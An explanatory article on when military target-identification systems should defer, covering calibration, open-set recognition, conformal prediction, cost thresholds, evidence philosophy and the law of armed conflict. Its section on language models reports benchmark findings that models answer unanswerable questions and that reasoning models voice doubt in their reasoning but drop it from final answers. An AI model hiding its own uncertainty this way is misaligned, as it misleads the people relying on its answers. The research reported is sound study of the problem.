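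This recalibration takes almost no computation and works well on cases like those in the test set. But the unfamiliar drone also gets 73.6 per cent, because its scores have the same differences as the fighter's. Choosing the divisor requires labelled cases from the conditions in which the classifier will be used. If the Air Force program was right 90 per cent of the time on test images that resembled its training images, recalibrating it on those images would have changed nothing. If nine in ten test cases are civilian, the divisor will mostly suit civilian craft, and the network may remain overconfident about hostile ones.

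Engineers can instead train several networks, called an ensemble, from different random starting weights and compare their answers. If five networks each give a boat a 50 per cent chance of being hostile, the evidence looks balanced. If they give 90, 90, 50, 10 and 10 per cent, the average is the same, but the disagreement suggests that the training examples were not enough to classify boats like this one. An ensemble of five therefore partly distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence, but needs five times the computation. Its weakness is that the networks share their training data, much as the ships that misidentified a radar shared copies of the same faulty library. If every missile boat in the images lay in harbour, all five networks may have learned to recognise harbours, and would then all mistake a fishing boat at a quay for a missile boat.

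Evidential networks aim for this separation with a single network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class. With three classes, the belief in a class is its evidence divided by the sum of the total evidence and 3, and the uncommitted weight is 3 divided by the same sum. Evidence of 27 for "missile boat" and none for the others gives a belief of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Evidence of 13.5 each for "missile boat" and "fishing boat" gives 0.45 each, again with 0.1 uncommitted. With no evidence, the uncommitted weight is 1. These are belief functions whose weights come from training, and this limits them. Every ordinary training example has a correct class, so the network is rarely trained to output no evidence, and it can still output a lot of evidence for an unfamiliar object with strong features.

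### Objects that are not on the list

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles the training data before trusting any label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls this open-set recognition, in which the system must classify known objects correctly and reject unknown ones. One method it covers measures how far the activity in the network's second-to-last layer is from the typical pattern for each known class, then converts that distance into a probability of rejection.

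*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) applies a two-stage version of this idea, OpenMax, to drone radio signals. The training data contains *N* known types. The test data also contains types that never appeared in training, and the correct output for all of those is one extra label, "unknown".

The label "unknown" is useful, but it covers everything from a new attack drone to a child's toy. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (November 2026) describes a network for radar that generates artificial training data from physical parameters, so that mechanically different unknown drones form separate clusters without retraining. An operator could then learn that today's unknown drone resembles yesterday's, though this would not be evidence of whose it is.

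A familiar object can produce an unfamiliar input. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition from radar images, lists both new target categories and unseen imaging conditions among the things a system must handle. A well-known tank seen from a new angle may trigger the same warning as an uncatalogued vehicle.

False alarms are the main problem. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and that 1 object in 100 is unfamiliar. Of 10,000 objects, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so 84 per cent of its warnings are false. The other five unfamiliar objects receive an ordinary label. Even the 95 per cent is doubtful, because engineers can measure it only on unfamiliar objects they thought to include. According to the survey, it is hard to generalise from these to the enormous range of possible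 unknowns.

### When a sensor drops out

Many recent experiments on missing sensors involve driverless cars, which combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. Networks trained on both tend to rely too heavily on the stronger sensor, usually LiDAR. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) counters this by first training a camera-only pathway. In the later phases, the network receives data from both sensors half the time, only the camera a quarter of the time and only LiDAR the remaining quarter. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses a simpler method, skipping fusion when one sensor is missing and passing on the data from the other.

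*MambaFusion* (2026) reports results for an object-detection network trained with a 15 per cent probability of losing a sensor. The network kept 85.2 per cent of its normal detection score without cameras and 67.3 per cent without LiDAR. LiDAR mattered more because the task was to locate objects precisely in three dimensions. A military classifier might depend more on the camera, since radar can locate a boat but can't show its flag.

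*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) finds that fusing a faulty sensor with a good one can give worse results than using the good one alone. Sensor failures and calibration drift, in which sensors slip out of alignment, can lower leading methods' scores on a measure of scene labeling by 5 to 16 percentage points. The proposed remedy estimates how reliable the camera data is and gives it less weight when it looks poor. Under sensor failures, this method lost 1.2 points, while a strong earlier method lost about 5.

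These are good results for cars, but they measure whether the network still finds and labels objects, not whether its confidence falls with its accuracy. A fusion system whose accuracy drops from 95 to 80 per cent while its confidence stays at 95 per cent is dangerous, and these scores don't show that mismatch. The averages may also hide the distinction that matters most, since a system could keep most of its score for vehicles while losing all ability to tell an ambulance from an army truck.

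### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. That frequency is called coverage here, and it is different from the share of cases a classifier answers. The method works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Engineers set aside labelled cases and record the percentage that the network gave to the true label for each. To achieve 90 per cent coverage with 999 such cases, they rank these percentages from highest to lowest and take the 900th as the cutoff. (With *n* cases and a permitted error rate of α, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) The system then returns every label that reaches the cutoff.

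Suppose the cutoff is 30 per cent. A contact with 92 per cent for "hostile", 5 for "civilian" and 3 for "friend" gets the set {hostile}. A second contact with 48, 44 and 8 per cent gets {hostile, civilian}. An ordinary classifier would label the second contact hostile. The set shows that the method can't rule out "civilian" at the chosen error rate, which is a reason to defer because the two labels require opposite actions. It also shows what evidence to look for next. A radio call might distinguish a hostile vessel from a civilian one, whereas a better measurement of its speed might not. A larger set isn't always a reason to wait. With {enemy corvette, enemy destroyer}, the type of ship is uncertain, but both labels are hostile.

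The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. An invented example with 1,000 aircraft shows how little that can mean:

| Set returned | Civilian aircraft | Hostile aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| {civilian} | 820 | 80 |
| {hostile, civilian} | 60 | 5 |
| {hostile} | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The set contains the true class for 880 civilian and 20 hostile aircraft, which is 900 in 1,000 and matches the guaranteed 90 per cent coverage. But the sets leave out the true class for four out of five hostile aircraft. Of the 35 aircraft with the set {hostile}, 20 are civilian, so a crew would be badly wrong to read "90 per cent coverage" as "90 per cent of these are hostile".

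Engineers can calibrate each class separately, so that the guarantee holds for hostile and civilian aircraft individually, but they need enough examples of each. For 99 per cent coverage of hostile aircraft, they need at least 99 hostile cases. With fewer, the method has to include "hostile" in every prediction set. Armed forces have few hostile examples, and a thousand radar sweeps of ten aircraft don't solve this, because sweeps of the same aircraft aren't independent.

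Calibration by class still wouldn't tell the crew how many of the {hostile} aircraft are hostile, which also depends on the prior.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If half the aircraft in the table were hostile instead of a tenth, and nothing else changed, coverage would fall from 90 to 59 per cent. New weather, a repaired radar or an enemy with new equipment can also lower coverage, and the prediction sets won't necessarily grow as a warning. Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to use a classifier's uncertainty to decide when to defer in familiar conditions, but its guarantee is weakest at the start of a war, when conditions change most.

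### Language models that answer anyway

Maven, the US targeting software in the Minab case, contains a language model as well as image recognition. A language model can output "I don't know", so researchers can test directly whether it does so.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that were unanswerable. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, some needed newer information than the model had, and some lacked necessary facts that the team had deleted. Larger models abstained hardly more often than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*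 (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect this.

AbstentionBench tested models of the now old GPT-4o and o1 generation. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks in simulated software environments. The 263 tasks came in pairs. In one version the model should act, and in the other a single change meant it should refuse or ask. Scoring the pairs together stops a model from doing well by always acting or always refusing, and random behaviour scores no more than 25 per cent.

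The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models were right 80.6 per cent of the time when they should act and 59.1 per cent when they should abstain. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28 per cent of pairs correct. In one such task, a file's own data gave its version as 2024 but a registry gave 2025, a conflict like the one between the two records of the Minab site. In the categories where a model could discover the problem only while working, 74 per cent of failures came after the model had received the warning sign.

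Newer models in the Claude and Gemini families became better at abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families improved at acting but became worse at abstaining. A model can improve at one without improving at the other, so a buyer has to test for both.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan a robot's movements on 6,069 instructions they should not carry out, such as a request for an object missing from the picture. The best model abstained on 39.0 per cent of them, and a model made for robots abstained on 16.5 per cent. Better prompting raised the robot model's rate to 93.6 per cent. But every instruction called for abstention, so the test didn't measure whether the model also began to refuse sensible requests.

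*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench doesn't separate questions nobody could answer from questions that are too hard for the model. This difference matters in military identification because a specialist may be able to read a blurry image that the software can't. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. Testers might therefore learn something about how a model handles rare weapons by asking it about imaginary ones, although the result concerns text and may not hold for radar or images.

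### Accuracy in the field

The best-known figures for Maven are that it identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated them in 2026, but they are Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report and are too old to describe the version that US forces used against Iran. They also omit the confidence attached to the wrong answers, which is what a user most needs to know. A program that is right 60 per cent of the time and flags most of its errors as doubtful could be more useful than one that is right 80 per cent of the time but reports every answer as certain.

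An older figure is worse. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent.

Accurate detection can also lead to harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection provided no evidence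 about who was inside.

The same analysis, which The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
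| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes, but deaths per strike also increased by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The counts seem to include weaker reports too. The two periods alone add up to 104 deaths, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the minimum since 2007 at 91, counting only deaths that US forces have confirmed (five) or for which Airwars graded the reporting as fair.

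Shabibi describes other changes from the same time. The Trump administration had loosened the rule that required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It had also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) independently describes the lower standard of certainty and the shift in authority. The Intercept (2020) dates the decision that removed the near-certainty rule to March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore includes some strikes under the looser rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

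The article concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either. Comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules would be a much better test, but outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

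## When to refuse: costs, thresholds and the amount of evidence

When a classifier gives a calibrated 94 per cent probability that an object is hostile, the decision to attack it, leave it alone or wait should also depend on how bad each mistake would be and how much harm a delay would do. The standard rule for weighing these comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which a classifier should abstain when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining.

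### Comparing three costs

Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile. *F* is the cost of attacking an object that isn't hostile, *M* the cost of leaving a hostile one alone, and *d* the cost of deferring. If correct decisions cost nothing, the average costs over many objects with the same *p* are:

- Attack: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- Leave alone: *p* × *M*
- Defer: *d*

Attacking costs less than deferring if (1 − *p*)*F* < *d*, or *p* > 1 − *d*/*F*. Leaving the object alone costs less than deferring if *p* < *d*/*M*. The crew should defer when *p* is between these two bounds. The bounds meet when *d* reaches *FM*/(*F* + *M*), and if *d* is any higher, deferring is never the best choice.

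With *F* = 1,000 and *M* = 100, which are illustrative figures, the bounds are:

| Cost of deferring | Attack if *p* is above | Leave alone if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 90.9 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

The aircraft that turned towards the ship and descended was hostile with probability 30 per cent. Attacking it would cost 700 on average, leaving it alone 30 and deferring 2, so the crew should defer. If urgency raises the cost of deferring to 50, they should leave it alone. For an aircraft at 96 per cent, the same increase would change the decision from deferring to attacking. Urgency therefore narrows the range of probabilities in which the crew should defer from both ends. When deferring costs about 91, that range disappears and the crew has a single threshold of *F*/(*F* + *M*), or 0.909. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal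 Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula for classifiers that cannot abstain.

As an aircraft approaches, *d* keeps rising. *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (2015) studies thresholds for losses that change over time, including losses that the user knows only as a range.

A single deferral cost, *d*, also ignores the fact that waiting matters little if the object is harmless and a lot if it is hostile. CATWAY (Derner, 2026), a program that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse, sets a separate cost for each response under each true condition. Suppose deferring costs 1 for a harmless aircraft and 30 for a hostile one. If the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *p*, is 0.98, deferring costs 29.4 on average and attacking costs 20,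 so the crew should attack. The correct threshold for attacking is 97.1 per cent, whereas with a flat deferral cost of 2 the crew would have waited for 99.8 per cent.

The crew doesn't always need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But when the threshold is near 0.998, small errors matter and are hard to detect. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 0.2 per cent of a system's "hostile" labels are wrong, a navy would need about 1,500 such labels in tests, all of them correct.

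Poor calibration can make the rule fail completely. The Air Force program claimed 90 per cent confidence but was right 25 per cent of the time. If it had been labelling aircraft hostile, the average cost of an attack would have appeared to be 100 but would really have been 750. A coarse measure of confidence causes the opposite problem. Derner estimated a language model's confidence by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed, and often all ten did. For two of the six model configurations, a rule that used only this count never carried out a clear instruction.

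### Who sets the costs

The figures above assume that attacking one harmless object is as bad as leaving ten hostile ones alone. No sensor trial can show whether that is right. Derner describes such values as preferences, not estimates, and Ralston expects them to rely heavily on commanders' subjective judgement. He lists factors for commanders to consider, including the weapons that hostile aircraft carry, the vulnerability of their likely targets, and the military and political consequences of friendly fire. Civilians are not on the list, and his example counts neutral aircraft as friends. A single *F* would treat shooting down an airliner with 300 passengers and shooting down a friendly drone as equally bad. The people aboard the airliner have no say in who should set these values or whose deaths they should include, which are moral and political questions.

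Any threshold implies a value for lives, even though some people object to assigning one at all. A crew that can't defer and attacks only above 95 per cent is treating one wrongful attack as equal to 19 missed threats. Writing down *F* and *M* at least lets others dispute them. Many moral philosophers hold that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death, which supports making *F* larger than *M* but doesn't determine how much larger.

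Designers can avoid stating *d*. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of deferring is hard to define when it comes in different units from the cost of an error, as minutes and lives do. A designer can instead cap the average loss on answered cases and answer as many as possible, though setting the cap is still a moral choice. Another option is to fix the share of cases to answer and minimise the loss. Franc and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same kind of rule as stating *d*, a threshold on expected loss.

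Such demands may also rule out most threshold settings. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, lets military users set limits on a system's performance instead of assigning costs. In some of the experiments, 25 per cent of the possible threshold settings met the limits with one classifier and 1 per cent with another.

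A cap on error rates can sound stricter than it is. Ralston considers a cap of 1 per cent on the share of friendly aircraft that the system declares hostile. If 990 of every 1,000 aircraft are friendly, this allows almost ten friendly aircraft to be declared hostile, about as many as there are hostile aircraft.

Ralston's calculation with costs is more cautious. When nine in ten aircraft are friendly, his example system declares only 0.06 per cent of friendly aircraft hostile, but it also declares only 13 per cent of hostile aircraft hostile. Another 65 per cent of hostile aircraft get the label "unknown, assume enemy", which is a reason to find out more but in general would not lead to an attack.

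### Ways of deferring

Chow's rule gives deferring one fixed price, but the crew can defer in several ways, each with its own price.

When the classifier refuses to decide, operators can wait for another radar sweep. But an aircraft approaching at 480 knots comes 8 nautical miles closer every minute, so waiting helps only if the next minute is likely to reveal something. They can use another sensor, which may mean switching on a radar that gives away the ship's position. They can also use a coarser label, such as "fighter" instead of a list of models. This takes no time, but it is enough to decide what to do only if every type under the label calls for the same action.

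A person who reviews a case may bring new knowledge to it but can also make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the cost of a review. The paper studies a program that predicts when a river will be dangerously warm for salmon.

The same addition matters a great deal for the aircraft at 30 per cent. Suppose a review costs 2 and the reviewer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether the aircraft is hostile or not. The full cost of passing on the case is then:

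2 + 0.05 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1,000) = 38.5

Leaving the aircraft alone costs only 30. The reviewer sometimes orders attacks on harmless aircraft by mistake, so referring an aircraft that is probably harmless puts it in new danger. With this reviewer, the crew should leave an aircraft alone if its probability of being hostile is below 36 per cent, rather than below 2 per cent. A reviewer who could stop attacks but not order them would not create this danger.

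Yu and colleagues also show that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the program on the cases it hands over. In their test, the reviewer had to be about 93 per cent accurate.

### What another observation is worth

The value of information is the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of acting after an observation. The observation is worth making if it costs less than this value.

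Suppose the ship's long-range camera would indicate "hostile" for 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 1 per cent of others. Without the camera, the crew would leave alone an aircraft with a 30 per cent probability of being hostile, at an average cost of 30. With it, they would attack only after a "hostile" reading, which raises the probability to 98 per cent. Across all aircraft that start at 30 per cent, they would attack a harmless one in 0.7 per cent of cases and leave a hostile one alone in 1.5 per cent, for an average cost of 7 + 1.5 = 8.5. The camera lowers the average cost by 21.5, so the crew should use it if the delay costs less than that.

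A weaker sensor indicates "hostile" for 80 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of others. One "hostile" reading would raise the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 30 to 77 per cent. The crew would still leave the aircraft alone, because 77 per cent is below the 91 per cent threshold, so a single reading from this sensor has no value for this decision.

Two independent readings from it are worth 12.2. If both indicate "hostile", the probability reaches 96 per cent and the crew would attack. A system that calculates the value of each reading separately would never take the first one, and so would miss the benefit of having both.

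Even perfect information is worth no more than the loss it prevents. With these loss values, that loss is greatest at *p* = 0.909, where attacking and leaving the object alone each lead to an average loss of 90.9. So once deferring itself adds a loss of about 91, it is no longer worthwhile, whatever the crew might learn.

### When to stop looking

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test for deciding when to stop collecting observations. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and stops when the product passes an upper or lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates the user will accept.

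If the user accepts a system that declares about 0.1 per cent of harmless aircraft hostile and clears 5 per cent of hostile ones, the upper limit is 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950 and the lower limit is 0.05 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.05. With the weaker sensor, each "hostile" reading multiplies the total by 8 and any other reading multiplies it by 0.22. Four "hostile" readings in a row take the total above the upper limit, and two other readings in a row take it below the lower one. The system would clear 81 per cent of harmless aircraft after two readings and spend more time on those with mixed readings. If the readings are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

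Repeated readings, such as repeated challenges to a broken transponder, are often not independent. Laine (2005) experimented with radar data in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* and reports that target recognition may improve when the sensors are less correlated. The results also depended on the number of looks, the priors and how often the system could refuse.

Wald's limits leave out the prior. If 5 per cent of aircraft are hostile, a likelihood ratio of 950 gives a 98 per cent probability that an aircraft is hostile, which is below the bound for attacking when deferring costs 2. A system with a good prior can use the cost bounds as its limits instead, but it also has to allow for the five minutes. The full calculation starts from the last possible moment, when the crew must choose between attacking and leaving the aircraft alone, and works backwards, comparing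 acting now with taking one more look at each step. Chow's fixed *d* is a rough substitute for this calculation.

### An area where 98 per cent of tracks were hostile

These calculations assume that *p* is a complete summary of the evidence. A thought experiment shows why some people reject that assumption. Suppose a crew knows from records that 98 per cent of past tracks in an area were hostile. A new track appears there, and the crew knows nothing else about it. This is an idealisation, since even a few seconds of radar give a speed. Should the crew attack?

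If deferring costs 2, they should look further, because 98 per cent is below 99.8. Both sides in the dispute can accept that. They disagree when deferring costs more than 20. The argument for attacking then runs:

1. The crew should choose the action with the lowest expected cost.
2. Expected cost depends only on the probabilities and the costs.
3. The new track comes from the same population as the old ones, so it is hostile with probability 98 per cent.
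4. Attacking therefore costs 20 on average, leaving the track alone costs 98, and deferring costs more than 20.
5. So the crew should attack.

Attacking 1,000 such tracks would hit 20 harmless objects, while leaving them alone would let 980 hostile ones go, or 49 missed threats for each harmless object spared.

The argument against attacking accepts the 98 per cent but denies that it is enough:

1. A crew may attack an object only if it has evidence that this object is hostile.
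2. Evidence about this object has to depend on what the object is, so that it would probably have been different if the object were harmless.
3. The record of past tracks would have been the same whatever this object is.
4. So the crew has no evidence that this object is hostile and may not attack.

Legal philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, describes a pedestrian injured by a bus on a route where the Blue Bus Company runs 75 per cent of the buses. In another example, Joel carries a television away from a looted shop. Ninety-nine of the 100 televisions that left the shop that day were stolen, and nobody knows whether his was the one that was paid for. Many people think that a court shouldn't find against the company or Joel on this evidence alone, although the figures seem to meet the usual standards of proof.

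One explanation, also used in the second premise above, is sensitivity, the idea that a verdict should depend on evidence that tracks the truth. Ross objects that this rules out every mistaken verdict, even one based on many convincing witnesses who all happened to be wrong. Surely a court can sometimes reach a false verdict without doing anything wrong.

The philosopher Martin Smith proposes instead that evidence justifies a verdict only if an error would need explaining. If an eyewitness is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If Joel's television was the one that was paid for, nothing needs explaining, because one of the 100 had to be. A harmless track in the 98 per cent area needs no explanation either, since one track in 50 there is harmless. However, Smith's test would also exclude a DNA match with a one in ten million chance of error, because chance matches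 do sometimes occur. Some critics think it would exclude fingerprints too.

The comparison with courts has limits. Ross notes that a court must treat a defendant as either guilty or not, while a person can hold and act on a belief that something is merely probable. A crew can believe that a contact is "probably hostile", but firing a missile is as all-or-nothing as a verdict and harder to reverse. On the other hand, holding fire can do more harm than acquitting Joel, because the crew may lose the ship, while a mistaken acquittal would leave the theft of a television unpunished.

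### Is all evidence statistical?

A defender of the probability argument can reply that the evidence people trust is statistical too. A camera's "hostile" reading counts as evidence only because such readings have usually been right.

Unlike the record, though, the camera's reading depends on the object in front of it. A harmless aircraft would probably have produced a different reading. *Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence* defends the similar idea that individual evidence is about the individual in a way that bare statistics are not. The difference matters for harmless objects, because a crew that attacks everything in the area targets all of them, while a crew that first requires a "hostile" reading from the camera spares 99 in 100.

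Probability theory can express the distinction, but not settle it. If the prior comes from the area's record, the track's presence in the area adds nothing, so its likelihood ratio is 1. But if the crew had started from a larger region where 20 per cent of tracks were hostile, the same position would have counted as an observation with a likelihood ratio of 196, and would have looked like excellent evidence about this object. Anyone writing a rule that requires specific evidence therefore has to state explicitly that location alone doesn't count.

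This question arose in practice with signature strikes, in which US drones attacked unidentified people on the basis of their patterns of behaviour. In 2013 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thought that some signatures, such as handling explosives, could be adequate, but that being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity was not. The inadequate signature is close to the thought experiment, since it is based on where a person is and very little on what he is doing.

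### The weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence about it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight because it adds to what we know.

A record of 9,800 hostile tracks in 10,000 therefore has more weight as evidence about the area than a record of 49 in 50, but it adds no information about the new track.

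Bayesians can reply that their method already accounts for weight. A probability based on little evidence is more likely to change after another observation, so that observation is worth more and deferring makes more sense. But if the crew can't learn anything else in time, they still have to choose, and it isn't obvious how weight could help them. Keynes himself was perplexed about whether weight should affect action.

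The better reason to care about weight is that the 98 per cent may be wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has left the area and that only one track in ten there is now hostile. The probability for the new track is then 89 per cent, and if there is no time to defer, the crew should not engage it. A Bayesian would rightly say that the crew should have used 89 per cent from the start. But a program that counts past tracks would still display 98 per cent, and with no observation of the new track, nothing on the screen would suggest that the area had changed.

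The record may also have been wrong from the start. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the US government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence proved them innocent. A database compiled this way would show a high share of hostile people wherever there had been strikes. Making the database larger would not protect against this error, though observing each new target independently would give some protection.

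### A rule in two parts

The probability argument is sound if the 98 per cent is right and the costs include everything that matters. A targeting system can't establish either of these from its own records, and an attack can't be undone. That is a good reason to require some evidence about the object itself as well as a high probability. The system should recommend an attack only if both of these hold:

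- The probability that the object is hostile exceeds 1 − *d*/*F*, or *F*/(*F* + *M*) once there is no room left to defer.
- The evidence includes a set minimum of observations that are specific to this object, independent of one another and recent.

If either fails, the system should defer and show which one failed. If time runs out, the default is to hold fire, but the display should show the object as unresolved, not harmless.

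A designer has to specify the minimum evidence in numbers. For an aircraft, it might be two sources with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 10, both from the last five minutes. The two sources must not share a weakness. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two security cameras pointing at the same spot. For a building, the evidence might have to be from the last month, a test that the entry for the school in Minab would have failed.

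A threshold on *p* catches ambiguous cases but can miss unfamiliar ones. For those, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate filter in front of the classifier, which also makes it clear why the system refused.

Yu and colleagues added such a second condition to their river program. If a day's data looked unfamiliar, the program set the chance of error at 50 per cent or higher, which in practice sent the case to a reviewer. When they moved the program to ten other river stations, it flagged every case. That gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only if reviewers were always right and had unlimited time. A ship's system might similarly refuse every case in unfamiliar waters.

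### The cost in missed threats

Requiring specific evidence also has a drawback. The following figures are for 1,000 tracks in the 98 per cent area, with the same costs as before but without the cost of using the sensors. The minimum evidence required is one "hostile" reading.

| Policy | Hostile left alone | Harmless attacked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every track | 0 | 20 | 20,000 |
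| Require a reading from the camera | 49 | 0.2 | 5,100 |
| Require a reading from the weaker sensor | 196 | 2 | 21,600 |
| Require a reading when no sensor is available | 980 | 0 | 98,000 |

The two parts of the rule agree for the camera, because its reading is worth having on cost alone. With the weaker sensor, the requirement raises the total cost slightly. A "not hostile" reading from that sensor still leaves a 91.6 per cent probability that the object is hostile, just above the threshold of 90.9, so someone who considered only costs would attack anyway. The rule spares 18 more harmless objects but lets 196 hostile ones go.

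With no sensor at all, a supporter of the rule has to accept 49 missed threats for each harmless object spared, when the stated values of *F* and *M* justify only ten. The supporter could argue that *F* should be at least 49 times *M*, that nobody should trust the 98 per cent, or that people have a claim not to be killed merely for being in a certain place, whatever the totals. The second argument will often be true in practice. The two sides' real disagreement is about the third, and more data wouldn't settle it.

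The table probably overstates the harm from missed threats, because some hostile objects later provide specific evidence, for instance by pointing a fire-control radar at the ship. Sometimes this evidence comes too late, and hesitation has caused harm in real air defence cases. The law also sets standards of certainty, and a commander can't lower them to avoid missing threats as freely as in this calculation.

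Better sensors reduce the number of hostile tracks that fail to meet the minimum amount of evidence in time, and they do so more safely than lowering the minimum would. Ralston compares his system of four sources with one of seven, where the three extra sources are mediocre but independent of the rest. When the thresholds are set so that each system declares half of all hostile aircraft hostile, the four-source system wrongly declares about 1 per cent of friends hostile, and the seven-source system about 0.2 per cent. A navy can estimate before a war how many hostile tracks would fail to meet the minimum in time by running exercises in which it knows each object's identity and counting the "hostile" tracks that do.

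## What law and policy require in case of doubt

A commander can't set the threshold for an attack only by weighing the consequences of possible errors, because the law of armed conflict already settles part of that trade-off. Its rules on doubt place duties on governments and on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, but don't mention software. How the rules apply to a classifier depends on whether people can still meet those duties while relying on a program that always gives an answer.

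### The treaty rules

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In the text that the Swiss FDFA, Switzerland's foreign ministry, publishes, four provisions bear directly on identification:

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | There is doubt whether a person is a civilian | Treat the person as a civilian |
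| Article 52(3) | There is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in military use | Presume that it is not |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Someone plans or decides on an attack | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective |
| Article 57(2)(b) | It becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive | Cancel or suspend the attack |

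Articles 50(1) and 52(3) presume civilian status only in case of doubt. The reviewers of the Minab site had high confidence in its military label, so the presumption in Article 52(3), which names schools, was not triggered. The duty to verify applies even when no one doubts the target, so it is more useful against an old record that looks complete.

How much checking the duty requires depends on what is feasible. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer with five minutes may be able to do little more than radio an aircraft, while planners with months to prepare a list of fixed sites can do far more. A confidence of 95 per cent might therefore satisfy the duty for the officer but not for the planners.

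The legal categories also differ from the labels on a display. Articles 50 and 52 protect civilians and civilian objects, not friendly forces. A crew that mistakes a friendly fighter aircraft for an enemy one has broken neither article, because its pilot is a combatant, and armed forces have to prevent such mistakes through their own orders. The presumption in Article 52(3) is narrower still, because it applies only once someone has recognised a building as, for example, a house or school. It does not cover an object that matches nothing on the classifier's list, although the duty to verify still applies.

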